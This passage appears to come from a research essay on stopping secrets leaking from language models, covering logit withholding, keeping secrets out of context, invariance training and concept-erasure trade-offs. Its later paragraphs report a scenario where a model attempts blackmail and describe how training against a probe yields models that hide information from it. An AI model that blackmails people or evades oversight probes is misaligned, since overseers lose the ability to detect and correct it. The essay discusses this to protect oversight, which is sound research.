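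A company worried about what outsiders can learn may only need to control the model's outputs. The simplest measure is to show fewer logits, since the probes that Fedzechkina and colleagues trained recovered much less when given only 20 per answer. Withholding the rest has little downside for the company, though customers who use logits lose some of them. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes another measure, meant to stop competitors from copying a model, which passes the logits through a trained matrix before release so that they carry less information. Neither measure affects secrets that leak through the model's text.

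A model cannot leak a secret it never receives, so keeping the secret out of the context protects the text, logits and activations. In Zhang's role-play scenes, removing the facts a character could not know stopped the leak in every open model. A company can often do this with ordinary software. To check a customer's PIN, for example, a program can compare the numbers and give the model only the result. But someone has to decide in advance what the model won't need, which is hard when an assistant's usefulness depends on remembering its user.

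If the model does need the secret, developers could train its output not to vary with it. They would give it the same request with different secrets, a and b, and penalise

KL(P(reply | a) ‖ P(reply | b))

If the probability of each possible reply were the same whichever secret the model held, the reply would contain no information about the secret. Telling a model never to reveal a number doesn't ensure this, because it can lead the model to avoid that number. A model protecting 37 would have to include 37 in lists of random numbers as often as it would if it were protecting something else.

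Any guarantee from training would cover only the kinds of request and secret used in that training, and small leaks can accumulate across replies. If each reply leaks 0.01 bits, 1,000 replies can leak up to 10 bits, more than the 6.6 bits in a random two-digit number. Using another word as a decoy to divert the model's attention requires no training, but it worked almost completely for one model and barely at all for another.

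For customers' privacy, these three measures look more promising than editing activations. Withholding logits takes little effort, and leaving a secret out is the only measure that also protects against someone who can read the activations.

### What removal costs

Researchers disagree about how much usefulness a model must lose when developers remove information from it. Simai and colleagues prove that erasing a property perfectly need not destroy anything else if the property is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. Teo and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found that perfect erasure without loss is often unattainable. These results are compatible because properties in real data are rarely independent of everything else.

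He and colleagues study cases where the property to be hidden is related to the task. In one, a hospital shares chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but it wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition.

As a simplified example, suppose 90% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 10% of the others. The hospital releases one number per patient, a·L + b·T, where L is 1 for a collapsed lung and T is 1 for a tube, and both are otherwise 0. The average is 0.9a + b for patients with a tube and 0.1a for the rest. To prevent a linear reader from detecting tubes, the hospital must make these averages equal, which requires b = −0.8a. If the number still depends on the lung, a is not zero, so b isn't either. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis therefore still reveals who has a tube. Setting b to zero fixes that,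 but the number then correlates with the tube through the diagnosis.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for linear readers whenever the task and the property are associated. They prefer the second option, which hides only what the diagnosis doesn't already imply. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost.

Their solution requires a known task and a known property. A general-purpose model has neither, because the next user might ask about the tube. Avitan and colleagues similarly point out that erasing a target concept can affect the many concepts correlated with it, and that developers usually don't know which of these they need to preserve. Stronger erasure can also mean keeping less of the representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the target became steadily harder to recover as the method preserved fewer dimensions.

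Removing task-irrelevant information may also harm oversight. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the activation directions that revealed the model's suspicion that it was being tested also helped keep it from attempting blackmail. If a bottleneck had discarded those directions as irrelevant to handling email, overseers would have lost that evidence of suspicion and the model would have been more likely to attempt blackmail.

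Training against a probe is riskier still, because it can stop the probe from detecting the information without removing it. This happened unintentionally with Noorbakhsh and colleagues' first modules, and Westphal and colleagues deliberately trained leaking models to produce the same effect. A developer who penalises whatever an overseer's probe detects may therefore end up with a model that passes the probe's check but still contains the information. It would be safer to keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking.

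Oversight is another reason to control outputs before editing activations. Unlearning has failed if a fact disappears from the model's answers but stays in its hidden states. But that result would suit a company that wants to keep a customer's secret from outsiders while its own staff can still inspect the model.
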